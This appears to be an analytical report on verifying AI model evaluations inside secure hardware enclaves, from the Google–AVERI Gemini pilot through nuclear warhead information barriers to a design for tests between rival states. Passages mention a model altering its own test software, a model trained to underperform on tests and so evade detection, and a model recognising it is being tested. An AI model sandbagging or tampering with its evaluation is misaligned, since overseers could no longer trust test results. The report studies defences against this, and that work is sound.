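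Each organisation set up a server called a Datasite, which is part of OpenMined's open-source PySyft software. The Datasite held the organisation's asset and a mock version in the same format. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. A researcher from either side could write test code against the mock versions and submit it with policies on how the code could use the real assets. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The Datasites then sent the real assets to the enclave over encrypted channels, and the enclave returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

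The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. The team had also planned to assess how long each organisation needed to get internal permission, but it published no figure. A real test would need a much longer review, since there was little to check in GPT-2 and five public questions.

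In the rehearsal, the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Participants found the technical detail overwhelming and asked for something like the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure website. The team also warned that the timing of messages between graphics processors in a large cluster could reveal facts about the model.

### The procedure in 2026

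*Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and others on an overlapping team, sets out a seven-step procedure for tests with real secrets. The table compares this procedure with what they report about AVERI's test.

| Step | General procedure | AVERI's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | The two sides gather their assets and confirm that they want to work together | Google brought Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI brought MLCommons' unused questions |
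| 2. Launch | One side starts and pays for the enclave | A Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 |
| 3. Attestation | Each side asks the enclave for a signed statement of its software | Google's services signed and verified the statement |
| 4. Mock assets | Either side may supply a stand-in, or name a standard interface | Not described |
| 5. Upload | Each side sends its code and secrets, with parts of the code blacked out if necessary | Google streamed in the weights, and AVERI encrypted the questions |
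| 6. Approval | Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve | AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code |
| 7. Run and release | The enclave sends the result to whoever the sides chose | AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded them |

Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years on policy research at OpenAI, announced AVERI in January 2026 as a new organisation to promote outside auditing of leading AI models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

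The test's questions came from AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives harmful answers. MLCommons keeps some AILuminate questions in reserve, and it had never shown the ones used here to any model. They covered chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The firms that supplied them worked under strict non-disclosure terms.

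Trask and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary secrecy often fails. One group of researchers found signs of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined, and another found that leaks raise scores more in larger models. The enclave prevents only cheating through leaked questions. Without a cap on the number of runs, a developer could still submit many versions of a model and publish the best score, as one company did when it privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking.

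### What the partners published

Trask and colleagues do not report a score, the number of prompts, the running time or the price of either test, and they mention no failed runs. Their figure for the enclave's slowdown, less than 5%, comes from Nvidia. The report shows that two organisations can complete the procedure with real secrets, but it gives very little evidence of how well the method works. Everyone who took part also helped to write the report, and half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

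The computing was probably cheap, and must have cost far less than the lawyers and engineers who prepared the test. According to The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter*, Google's public service runs Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at about 366 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and charges $0.40 per million tokens of output. At that speed and price, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 23 minutes and cost 20 cents. Even if the enclave ran ten times slower, the test would have taken less than four hours.

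The paper's diagram shows only overall results leaving the enclave, but AVERI's staff graded the answers by hand, so AVERI apparently received the full text of each answer. Human grading avoided the kind of noise that MLCommons warns automatic grading adds to AILuminate scores. It also meant that neither side had to approve grading code. Letting AVERI see the answers did Google no harm, since anyone can buy answers from the same model. Disclosure would matter for an unreleased military model, because its answers would show a rival government what it can do.

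A published score would also have had limits. In notes that refer to an early version of the benchmark, MLCommons cautions that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to grade, so the prompts differ from what real users type.

### Google as model owner and host

Trust in this test rested heavily on Google, as a list of the main components shows.

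| Component | Supplier | What AVERI could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Google | Nothing, by design |
| Code that runs the model | Google | Only part of it |
| PySyft | OpenMined | All of it, because the source code is public |
| Enclave's operating system | Google | The source code, but not whether the running version came from it |
| Signing and verifying the attestation | Google | Little, because Google did both |
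| Processors | Intel and Nvidia | Whether the chips were genuine |
| Building and machine | Google | Nothing |

The operating system is part of Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service for running approved programs on several parties' secrets. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses a private signing key, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly.

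The partners also relied on Google to sign and verify the attestation, although Trask and colleagues had designed the system so that each participant would check it. Google could therefore have approved a false enclave without the chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google, and plan to revisit the arrangement.

The uninspected code is a more basic problem. Blacked-out code was supposed to call only approved functions, but Gemini's software also used Google's own functions, and replacing them was too much work for the project. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The pilot therefore did not fully apply the rule to a proprietary model, the case the team had designed it for. The blacked-out code could read AVERI's questions, and AVERI had to rely on the rest of the enclave's software, much of it also from Google, to keep them from leaking.

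Google is very unlikely to have tried to steal a few benchmark questions. For most evaluators, the risk is that a well-meaning company stores their questions in a log and later trains a model on it by accident. The enclave protects well against this because no ordinary Google system receives a readable copy. It protects much less well against a host that deliberately builds a way to get the questions out.

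The 2024 rehearsal divided the roles better, because neither Anthropic nor the British institute owned the cloud. To copy that arrangement, Google would have to put its weights on a competitor's computers. Anthropic would have to change less, because it already runs its models on other companies' clouds.

Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off. The host cannot see the answers, so it would find it hard to tell when a test was going badly. It could still guess, for example from unusually long replies, which might suggest that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests. A simple remedy would be for both sides to record every launch and list every interrupted run when they publish the result.

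### A small model and a fixed list of questions

Isaac and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a "frontier class" model, which is generous. Google's *Gemini 2.5* explains that the smaller models in the series learn partly by distillation, which means they are trained to imitate a larger model. By March 2026, Google had released a successor that, according to The Decoder, scored 34 on a widely used index of model ability, 12 points more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

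A small model also made the engineering easier, because it fit on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 GB even at one byte per parameter, so it would require at least 13 such processors, with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues say their next milestone is testing on clusters of many machines.

Fixed questions are the easiest kind of test to run in an enclave because the model only receives and returns text and needs no other connection. Governments worry more about AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps. To test whether an agent can break into a company's network, an evaluator builds an imitation network for it to attack. That network is part of the secret test, so it would also have to run inside the enclave, and both sides would have much more code to approve.

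The list of approved functions would also stop working, because it restricts code written before the test, while an agent with a command line writes and runs new programs during it. Nobody can review those programs in advance, so only the enclave's lack of outside connections would keep the secrets in.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with such tests. They reason that if a model altered its own test software or weights, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This seems too optimistic, because the chip measures software only at launch and would not detect a later change unless engineers had added further checks.

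### Is the tested model the one people use?

Attestation could show AVERI what software was running, but not whether the weights were the ones Google used in its public service. Trask and colleagues describe no check of this. Google had no obvious reason to substitute a different model, but a developer facing a ban on its product would have one.

The *Attestable Audits* protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, who work at the University of Cambridge, includes such a check. It works as follows:

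1. After the audit, the enclave publishes its signed statement, which includes the model's fingerprint and the score, in a public log.
2. When the developer later offers the model to the public, it runs that service in an enclave too. This enclave fetches the statement from the log and includes it in its own attestation.
3. The developer loads the model. The enclave computes the model's fingerprint and stops if it differs from the one in the log.
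4. A user's software checks the attestation and sends an encrypted question. The answer comes back with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

A user who received a dangerous answer could use that statement to prove to a regulator that the audited model had produced the answer. An operator could also use the statements in its own defence. In an example from Schnabl and colleagues, a self-driving car company proves in court after an accident that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

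Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS's Nitro enclaves, using a public Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Unlike the Google pilot, the prototype protected no real secrets, but they published their measurements.

| | Ordinary processor with enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
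| Speed, tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because the team needed a machine twice as large to run the ordinary operating system as well. The lack of a graphics processor slowed the model far more. Generating 500 answers of 500 tokens would take about 38 hours in the enclave, compared with about 21 minutes on a graphics processor, though the enclave run would still cost only about $15. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a version with graphics processors might cost as little as five times the price of ordinary use, and later measurements on Nvidia's chips have been much better.

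The model's weights were compressed to four bits each so that it would fit in the enclave. The enclave can sign a statement that the compressed model came from the original, but this does not prove that the two are equally capable. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on knowledge questions, although part of that gap came from differences in how much text each version could take in. If the questions had been about making pathogens, the audit might have understated what the full model knew.

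A fingerprint of the weights would also miss other parts of the product, such as a hidden instruction at the start of each conversation or a filter that blocks some answers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a broader fingerprint for public agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications. An outsider could verify which model, scoring rules, prompt template and form of the application the agency had used, without seeing the model's weights. An AI audit would need to fingerprint a similar set of components.

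Running every public service in an enclave would be a large change for developers. It isn't far-fetched, since WhatsApp and Google already do something similar for AI requests from phones. Until then, an evaluator could compare behaviour. It would send the same harmless questions to the enclave and to the public service and look for differences. If the two models would answer a share d of such questions differently, the chance of finding no difference in k questions is

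(1 − d)<sup>k</sup>

If d is 1%, 300 questions would leave about a 5% chance of missing the switch. The evaluator would have to allow for natural variation, because most models do not give exactly the same answer twice. The bigger weakness is that a developer could make the two models differ only on dangerous questions. The evaluator can't send its secret questions to the public service without giving them away, but it could send questions it was about to retire.

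*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding security devices to AI chips. The devices could prove that particular automated tests had run at regular intervals during a model's training, which would make it harder for a developer to prepare a special version for the evaluator. No such devices are in use yet.

Two governments would find this harder than companies do. A military model has no public users who could check its attestation, and a rival could not send questions to a classified network. Repeated tests could easily show, at most, that this year's model file is the same as last year's.

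### Looking inside the model

AVERI saw only the model's answers, which may not reveal problems such as the model having recognised the test. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried inspecting a model's internals in an enclave.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the experiment. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave platform Pour Demain used, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The model was GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters and runs on eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors. Its Chinese developer, Zhipu, has published the weights, so this was another rehearsal without secrets. But GLM-5.1 was much larger than Google's model, and a year earlier Schnabl and colleagues had written that Nvidia's enclaves could not combine several graphics processors.

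Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The tool copies the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Pour Demain's design would also let an auditor alter those numbers to see how the answer changes, or identify which parts of the model handled a question.

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave made this work 33–38% slower, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use of a model. Their measurements, in seconds, show where the delay comes from.

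| How the model ran | No enclave | Enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 | 0.494 | 11% |
| With a speed-up turned off | 1.589 | 2.114 | 33% |
| With the speed-up off and vllm-lens attached | 1.567 | 2.168 | 38% |

The times appear to come from a smaller model, because McCann-Sayles and Verma list separate figures of 6.7% and 33.4% for GLM-5.1. The pattern is the same for both models. The main processor normally records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce one token, and the graphics processor then replays the whole recording on a single command. The replay skips the small pieces of code that vllm-lens uses to copy activations, so the tool has to turn the recording off, and the main processor must then send every instruction separately. In an enclave it must also encrypt this traffic, which slows each message slightly.

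Most of the slowdown comes from turning off the recording, which makes the model about 3.6 times slower even on an unprotected machine. With the enclave and vllm-lens added, the model is about 4.9 times slower than normal. McCann-Sayles and Verma think engineers could recover some of the speed by turning off the recording only for the layers the auditor wants to see.

The secrecy of the weights is a more serious concern than speed. Much of a language model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers x by a grid of weights W to give a new list y = Wx. Suppose an auditor could take home both x and y for one such step, where each list has 6,000 numbers. After 6,000 tokens, about ten pages of text, it could usually put the lists side by side as grids X and Y and calculate

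W = YX<sup>−1</sup>

That is every weight in the step, and repeating this for other steps would recover much of the model. So raw activations should stay in the enclave. The auditor could train a detector there, for example one that recognises when the model is lying, and export only the detector's accuracy. Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. The activations in this example would be about 144 MB, so even a crude limit on the size of exported files would stop the theft.

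### The government institutes

Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up at a university in 2024, used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. Trask and colleagues describe the Singapore test only briefly. They report that AVERI accepted the uninspected code, but do not say whether the institute did or who graded its results.

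The British institute had used only public data in 2024, so the Singapore test appears to be the first in which a state body put its own confidential test into an enclave with a company's secret model. It is a small step towards testing between states, because Singapore has friendly relations with the United States, Google wants to sell its products there, and losing these prompts would have been only a nuisance. A rival government testing a model for skill in cyberwarfare would have far more to lose if its prompts leaked.

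The United States began similar work in March 2026, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but not money. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says that the two will use PySyft to study how to run evaluations when the data, the model or the test must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The results will feed into voluntary standards. NIST named no model or date, and does not appear to have announced a test under the agreement.

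The centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a clear use for the method in DualChem, a test it developed with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test, which has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale's head of policy said it was essential that models had never been exposed to the questions, but Scale has already run the test on about 30 leading models. Unless it made special arrangements, it must have sent the questions to the developers of the commercial models.

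Government institutes from Britain, Singapore and the United States have all chosen OpenMined's software, PySyft, for this work. OpenMined lists Google, Microsoft and Meta among its early funders, and *Double Blind Evals* lists both Google and OpenMined as its lead author's affiliations. A Chinese institute might insist that both governments write a smaller program together instead, though these ties don't suggest that PySyft is unsafe.

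## How the cases compare and what states could adopt

Existing arrangements for analysing data that one party must keep from another differ mainly in who approves the code, what information may leave, who runs the machine and what a party loses if it breaks the rules.

| Case | Code approval | Output rule | Host | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research data centres | None, because approved researchers write their own code | Staff review each result in most countries | Statistical office | Loss of access, possibly prison |
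| OpenSAFELY | Officials approve the project, and the code becomes public | Two checkers review summary tables | Companies that already store the records | Exposure through the public code, criminal law |
| BeeKeeperAI | Hospital reads a description of the algorithm | One performance report per run | Hospital's cloud account | Lawsuit, loss of certification |
| Advertising clean rooms | Software or the other company approves queries | Minimum group sizes, query caps, noise | Google, AWS or Snowflake | Loss of access |
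| Dutch banks' joint monitoring | The banks' joint company runs its own searches | Alerts with limited detail | The joint company | Action by regulators |
| Merger clean teams | No code, but each side vets the other's employees | Outside lawyers edit reports | Online data room | Lawsuit, competition fines |
| Rented enclaves | Customers release keys only to approved code | Whatever the approved code returns | Cloud company | Lawsuit, with capped liability |
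| WhatsApp's private AI | Phones accept only code in a public log | Answers go only to the user | Meta | Action by regulators over false claims |
| Gemini test | Both sides, but AVERI could not read all of Google's code | AVERI received the model's answers | Google | None published |

Research data centres, OpenSAFELY and BeeKeeperAI mainly restrict results. They control what comes out, and nobody has to read the code they run. Rented enclaves, WhatsApp and the Gemini test mainly restrict code, since the hardware proves which program is running and that program determines what leaves. Advertising clean rooms restrict both because their customers send so many queries. The Dutch banks and merging companies limited which people or systems saw the raw data and how much detail they passed on.

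People still decide what can be released when each result is different. Checkers read research tables, and lawyers read clean team reports. Software can make the decision when the parties have fixed the form of the result in advance, as BeeKeeperAI's customers do. Rival states that fix the form in advance therefore don't need a judge whom both trust.

In eight of the nine cases, everyone relies on one organisation that runs the system or supplies its software. The exception is clean teams, where the files go straight to people chosen by the other company. Four of the eight use enclaves, which reduce this reliance but do not remove it. A host can cut off access by itself, and anyone who finds a breach in OpenSAFELY's public code can expose it. The other sanctions in the table need a court, a regulator or a certifying body.

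### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Rival states have tried something similar in nuclear arms control. An inspector can confirm that a sealed container holds weapons plutonium by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal classified details of the weapon. An information barrier takes the measurement inside a closed system and displays only whether the object meets agreed criteria.

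The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar summary from a Vienna research centre, the goal was to let IAEA inspectors monitor plutonium from weapons without learning anything that would help others build them. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list the three questions the device had to answer:

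- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapons material?
- Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

The device, the AVNG, combined a gamma-ray detector with a neutron counter. Its specification banned hard drives and required the software to be stored in read-only memory. Classified readings stayed in memory that lost its contents without power, and a "security watchdog" cut the power if anyone broke in. Shielding kept radio signals from carrying data out. The operator had only a few switches, and the output was yes or no.

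The device also had an open mode, which displayed the full measurements of unclassified samples so that inspectors could check its arithmetic. This check would be worthless if the device behaved differently in secure mode. The designers therefore used one computer to take the measurements and another to control the display. No data could pass from the control computer to the measuring computer, so the measuring computer never received the mode setting.

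American experts built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults in secure mode but not in open mode. Engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode hid the diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes only to the host. An enclave that crashed during an AI test would present the same difficulty, since an error message might contain part of a question or reveal how the model works.

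### How Russia and the United States checked the device

According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur 2019), VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, built the final AVNG with American funding. It demonstrated the device to American observers in June 2009, seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended.

Russia, as host, had to know that no secret could escape, and the device was certified on that point. The Americans had to know that the device's lights reflected a real measurement, which arms-control specialists call authentication. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues) explains how the Americans gained some confidence without entering the secure area where the device stood.

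The Americans had helped write the specification and seen the test results. Russia produced plutonium samples of certified mass and composition, and American experts checked the data from the samples' acceptance tests. Technicians then sealed the samples in containers and checked the seals again at the demonstration. The observers chose which sample the Russians measured next. They sat in a conference room with a telephone line to the operators and watched each morning's video in the afternoon. To make sure the video was not an old recording, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to place in front of the camera. They once telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave.

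The baggage tag served the same purpose as the random number in an attestation, which is to prove that the statement is new. Thron and colleagues conclude that such methods build confidence in layers but generally don't produce certainty.

### The British and Norwegian device

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first in this field between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that two jointly designed prototypes had their first field test in June 2009. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a later version, a light, battery-powered box made from standard electronic parts. It gives a pass or fail result for whether the plutonium contains more than a set proportion of plutonium-239.

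The team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the calculation, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. They wrote the software twice, in a language that is easier for people to read and in code closer to the machine's own instructions, to find out which was easier to authenticate. Britain and Norway stressed that the device was still a research tool.

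Their exercises also showed how little inspectors may learn on site. In 2010, Norwegian experts played inspectors at a British weapons establishment. The hosts withheld building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantling process, and could not rule out that the hosts might fake a measurement. According to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, an American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed that confidence in the process was easy to disrupt.

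### What remained unsolved

The main unsolved problem is that one side's inspection of the device can make the other side trust it less. Thomas Shea, who led the IAEA's work on the Trilateral Initiative, called this an unresolved issue at the 2014 seminar. If the inspectors take the device apart, the host may suspect that they have added a transmitter. If the host takes it back, the inspectors may suspect that it has been altered to always show green. Norway and the United Kingdom found that checking equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then guarding it, takes a lot of time.

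Hidden switches are another difficulty. The AVNG's measuring computer received no signal showing whether it was in open or secure mode, but a dishonest programmer could have made it recognise the certified samples from their radiation. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, write that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted system, partly because it is hard to show that a system has no such switches. Their prototype uses a 1970s processor design with about 4,200 transistors. The processor's designers could hardly have planned to cheat in a warhead inspection, and the chip is simple enough to examine closely. An Nvidia H100, the graphics processor used in the Gemini test, has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many.

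Physicists have also tried to keep secret information out of the electronics. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes sending neutrons through both the warhead and a secret filter, so that the detector records only their combined effect. The closest equivalent for AI is homomorphic encryption, which is far too slow for a large model.

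Inspectors must also know that the object in the container came from a warhead. Arms-control experts call this the initialisation problem, and AI evaluators face the same problem in confirming that the tested model is the one in use.

The Trilateral Initiative also failed politically. Washington and Moscow ended it in 2002, declared it a success and left each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. The three parties had drafted a model agreement, but those negotiations never took place, which shows that states may not use a verification device even if it works.

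### A test between two rival states

Suppose Country A has promised not to release an AI model that scores 50% or more on a test of how well it could help someone make a pathogen. Country B has written 1,000 questions for the test but will not share them with Country A, and Country A will not share its model.

The test would run on a server in Country A that has no network connection and that both governments would buy, seal and guard. OpenSAFELY leaves patient records with the companies that already store them and sends the code there, because leaked records would do more harm than leaked code. In this test, leaked weights would do more harm than leaked questions, because Country B can write new questions but Country A cannot make stolen weights secret again. Country B should therefore send its questions to Country A. A third country would be a more neutral host, but both governments would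 have to trust its intelligence service.

This choice disadvantages Country B because its questions would be stored in a rival's building. B should therefore use each question only once and leave out any that would reveal classified knowledge even after the test. This would weaken the test, but B would lose less if A broke into the server.

**Code approval.** The software would have three parts, which would run the model, grade its answers and release the result. Both governments would read and compile the grading and release programs, which could be as short as the functions in DataSHIELD's fixed menu. Country A would keep the code that runs its model secret, as BeeKeeperAI's customers do. That code could receive a question and pass an answer to the grader, but could not use a clock, save a file or send anything elsewhere. The enclave would clear its memory after every question so that the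 secret code could not combine information from several questions.

Multiple-choice questions would allow the simplest grader, but they can't show whether the model would write out a complete laboratory method. A public AI model could grade longer answers, but Country A might train its own model to phrase dangerous answers in ways the grader would miss.

Before using any secrets, the two governments would run the same software on a public model and public questions with every step visible, as in the AVNG's open mode. Each would then independently check the attestation before releasing its key.

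**Output.** The evaluation would run once for each declared version of the model, and both governments would receive a single pass or fail result at a time fixed in advance. This follows the warhead barriers; most of the commercial cases release more. The threshold has to stay fixed, because if inspectors could change the AVNG's mass threshold between measurements, they could work out the exact mass of plutonium in a few steps.

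A pass or fail doesn't show how close the score was to the limit, so the test needs plenty of questions. If a model's true score is 53%, it would fall below the 50% limit by chance in about 20% of tests with 200 questions, but in only about 3% of tests with 1,000.

**Sanction.** Either government could suspend testing and withhold its key, as Google can end a customer's access to its clean room. The agreement should define a breach by actions that both sides can observe, such as opening the sealed server or running an unapproved program. The Altice case shows the advantage, because the European Commission did not have to prove that anyone had used the information. Refusing a scheduled test should also count as a breach, because otherwise a government that expected its model to fail would decline the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes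 that nuclear non-proliferation rules already allow inspectors to treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A deposit in another country could cover small breaches.

### How much a result can leak

A score with 1,000 possible values can carry at most log<sub>2</sub>1,000 bits, or about 10, and a pass-or-fail result can carry at most 1 bit. The table shows how many runs a cheat would need to leak secrets of different sizes.

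| Secret | Size in bits | Runs with a 1,000-value score | Runs with pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each | 8 trillion | About 800 billion | 8 trillion |
| Wording of 1,000 questions of 500 characters, compressed to 2 bits per character | 1 million | About 100,000 | 1 million |
| Answers to 1,000 questions with four choices each | 2,000 | About 200 | 2,000 |
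| Which of 100 possible subjects the test covers | 100 | 11 | 100 |
| One yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At one run an hour, leaking a model's weights through a score with 1,000 possible values would take about 90 million years, so stealing a model this way is impractical. But in 11 runs a government could learn which subjects interest its rival, and an intelligence service may want that information most.

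The maximum leak grows in proportion to the number of runs. Four tests a year for ten years could leak about 400 bits through a score with 1,000 possible values. That is four times what is needed to convey the list of subjects, but less than half of what is needed for the wording of one question. With a pass or fail result, the ten-year limit is 40 bits. If a run can also end without a result, it has three possible outcomes and can carry about 1.6 bits, which raises the total to about 63. The agreement therefore needs to limit failed runs as well as successful ones.

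The time at which a test finishes can leak more information than the score. A program that can choose which second of an hour to finish in has 3,600 options and can send almost 12 bits, so the result should appear at a fixed time. Country A could also watch how much electricity the server used and guess which questions the model had refused. The British–Norwegian device ran on batteries, and an AI server could do the same for a short test. A server with eight graphics processors would draw about 10 kilowatts, so a four-hour test would need about 40 kilowatt-hours, roughly the capacity of a small electric car's battery.

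These limits apply only to what leaves through the approved output. Someone who broke the enclave could copy everything at once, so the calculation gives Country A no reason to trust the chip.

### What does not transfer from the commercial cases

The most obvious safeguard states would lose is enforcement by courts. The threat of prison, damages or a fine does little to restrain a foreign government, and substitutes such as deposits and joint tribunals could settle only small breaches.

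Rival states also have no cloud provider they both trust, unlike the newspaper and the retailer, which can both trust AWS. They would instead have to rely on seals, guards and machines that both had inspected.

Designers in most of the cases also assumed ordinary adversaries, such as a curious researcher, a careless engineer or a competitor who fears a lawsuit. These people are unlikely to attack the machine itself, but an intelligence service might.

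Companies and statistical offices also accept some leakage, because a typical mistake harms a few people. A clean room can let advertisers learn a little about each customer, and a research centre can call the remaining risk negligible. A government might not accept the leak of a single bit if it revealed whether its military model could plan a certain attack. Even an accurate pass or fail result would reveal this to a rival. The design above can therefore work only for facts that both governments have agreed to disclose.

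Many smaller practices carry over because they need no outside authority. Two governments can rehearse with mock data, apply the stricter of two limits, require both sides to approve any change, and publish the fingerprint of the questions before the test.

### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how states could test each other's models. They propose an enclave that runs only code both sides have approved, along with checks that the tested model is the one in use. They warn that today's AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Even if the hardware works, they add, the tests may be inadequate because researchers may not know how to measure many important properties of a model. Where the technology falls short, they suggest physical access, such as inspectors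 visiting data centres. They expect most of the methods they describe to need years of research.

Baker and colleagues, whose co-authors include AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, divide the wider problem into four tasks. States would have to verify that

1. declared models and their outputs came from the declared training and use;
2. the test results for those models are genuine;
3. known data centres have accounted for all their work; and
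4. nobody is hiding other data centres or large groups of chips.

The two-state design above covers only the second task. Country A could submit a weak model for testing and keep a stronger one elsewhere, and every step of the test would still work correctly.

For the remaining tasks, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as electricity use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. States could start on these soon, but their success depends on whether the people involved would keep a secret for their government. States could probably evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The proposal is a working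 paper that had not been through formal peer review, and many of the devices it describes do not exist yet.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a device to replace the trusted third party that rival states lack. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small processor that checks what the chip is doing. The design would be public so that every government could inspect it. The device would erase its keys if anyone tried to open it. The proposal shares this feature and some others with the AVNG, but would put them on every chip instead of in one room. Its proposers admit that early versions may have to compromise on security. They also say that detecting a model whose developer has trained it to do badly on tests is a very difficult open problem. Such a model would pass Country B's test, and neither the enclave nor the attestation would reveal the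 deception.

Some people who are wary of slowing AI down are also interested in this work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up the development of verification technology for agreements between parties that distrust each other. They also want the country to extend its lead over China, partly to increase its influence in negotiations, and they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks.

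### What governments had said by November 2026

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI testing but have announced no plan to test each other's models. At their September summit (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

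On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries also expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, but Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) gives the same account of his speech.

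Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent saying the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

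Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the talks to produce incident notices, not comprehensive rules for AI. One of them, Paul Triolo, thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information, a problem an enclave test would also have to solve.

Chip controls would make such a test harder. Bessent said in Shenzhen that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A jointly owned test server in China would need an exception to use those chips. If it used Chinese chips instead, American evaluators would be reluctant to send secret questions to a chip they could not inspect.

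Exchanging testing methods avoids most of these obstacles because it doesn't involve secrets. American and Chinese engineers could write a grading program together and run it on a public model, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.1, in both countries. If they could not agree on the code or reproduce each other's scores, they would find out before either government put model weights or test questions at risk.
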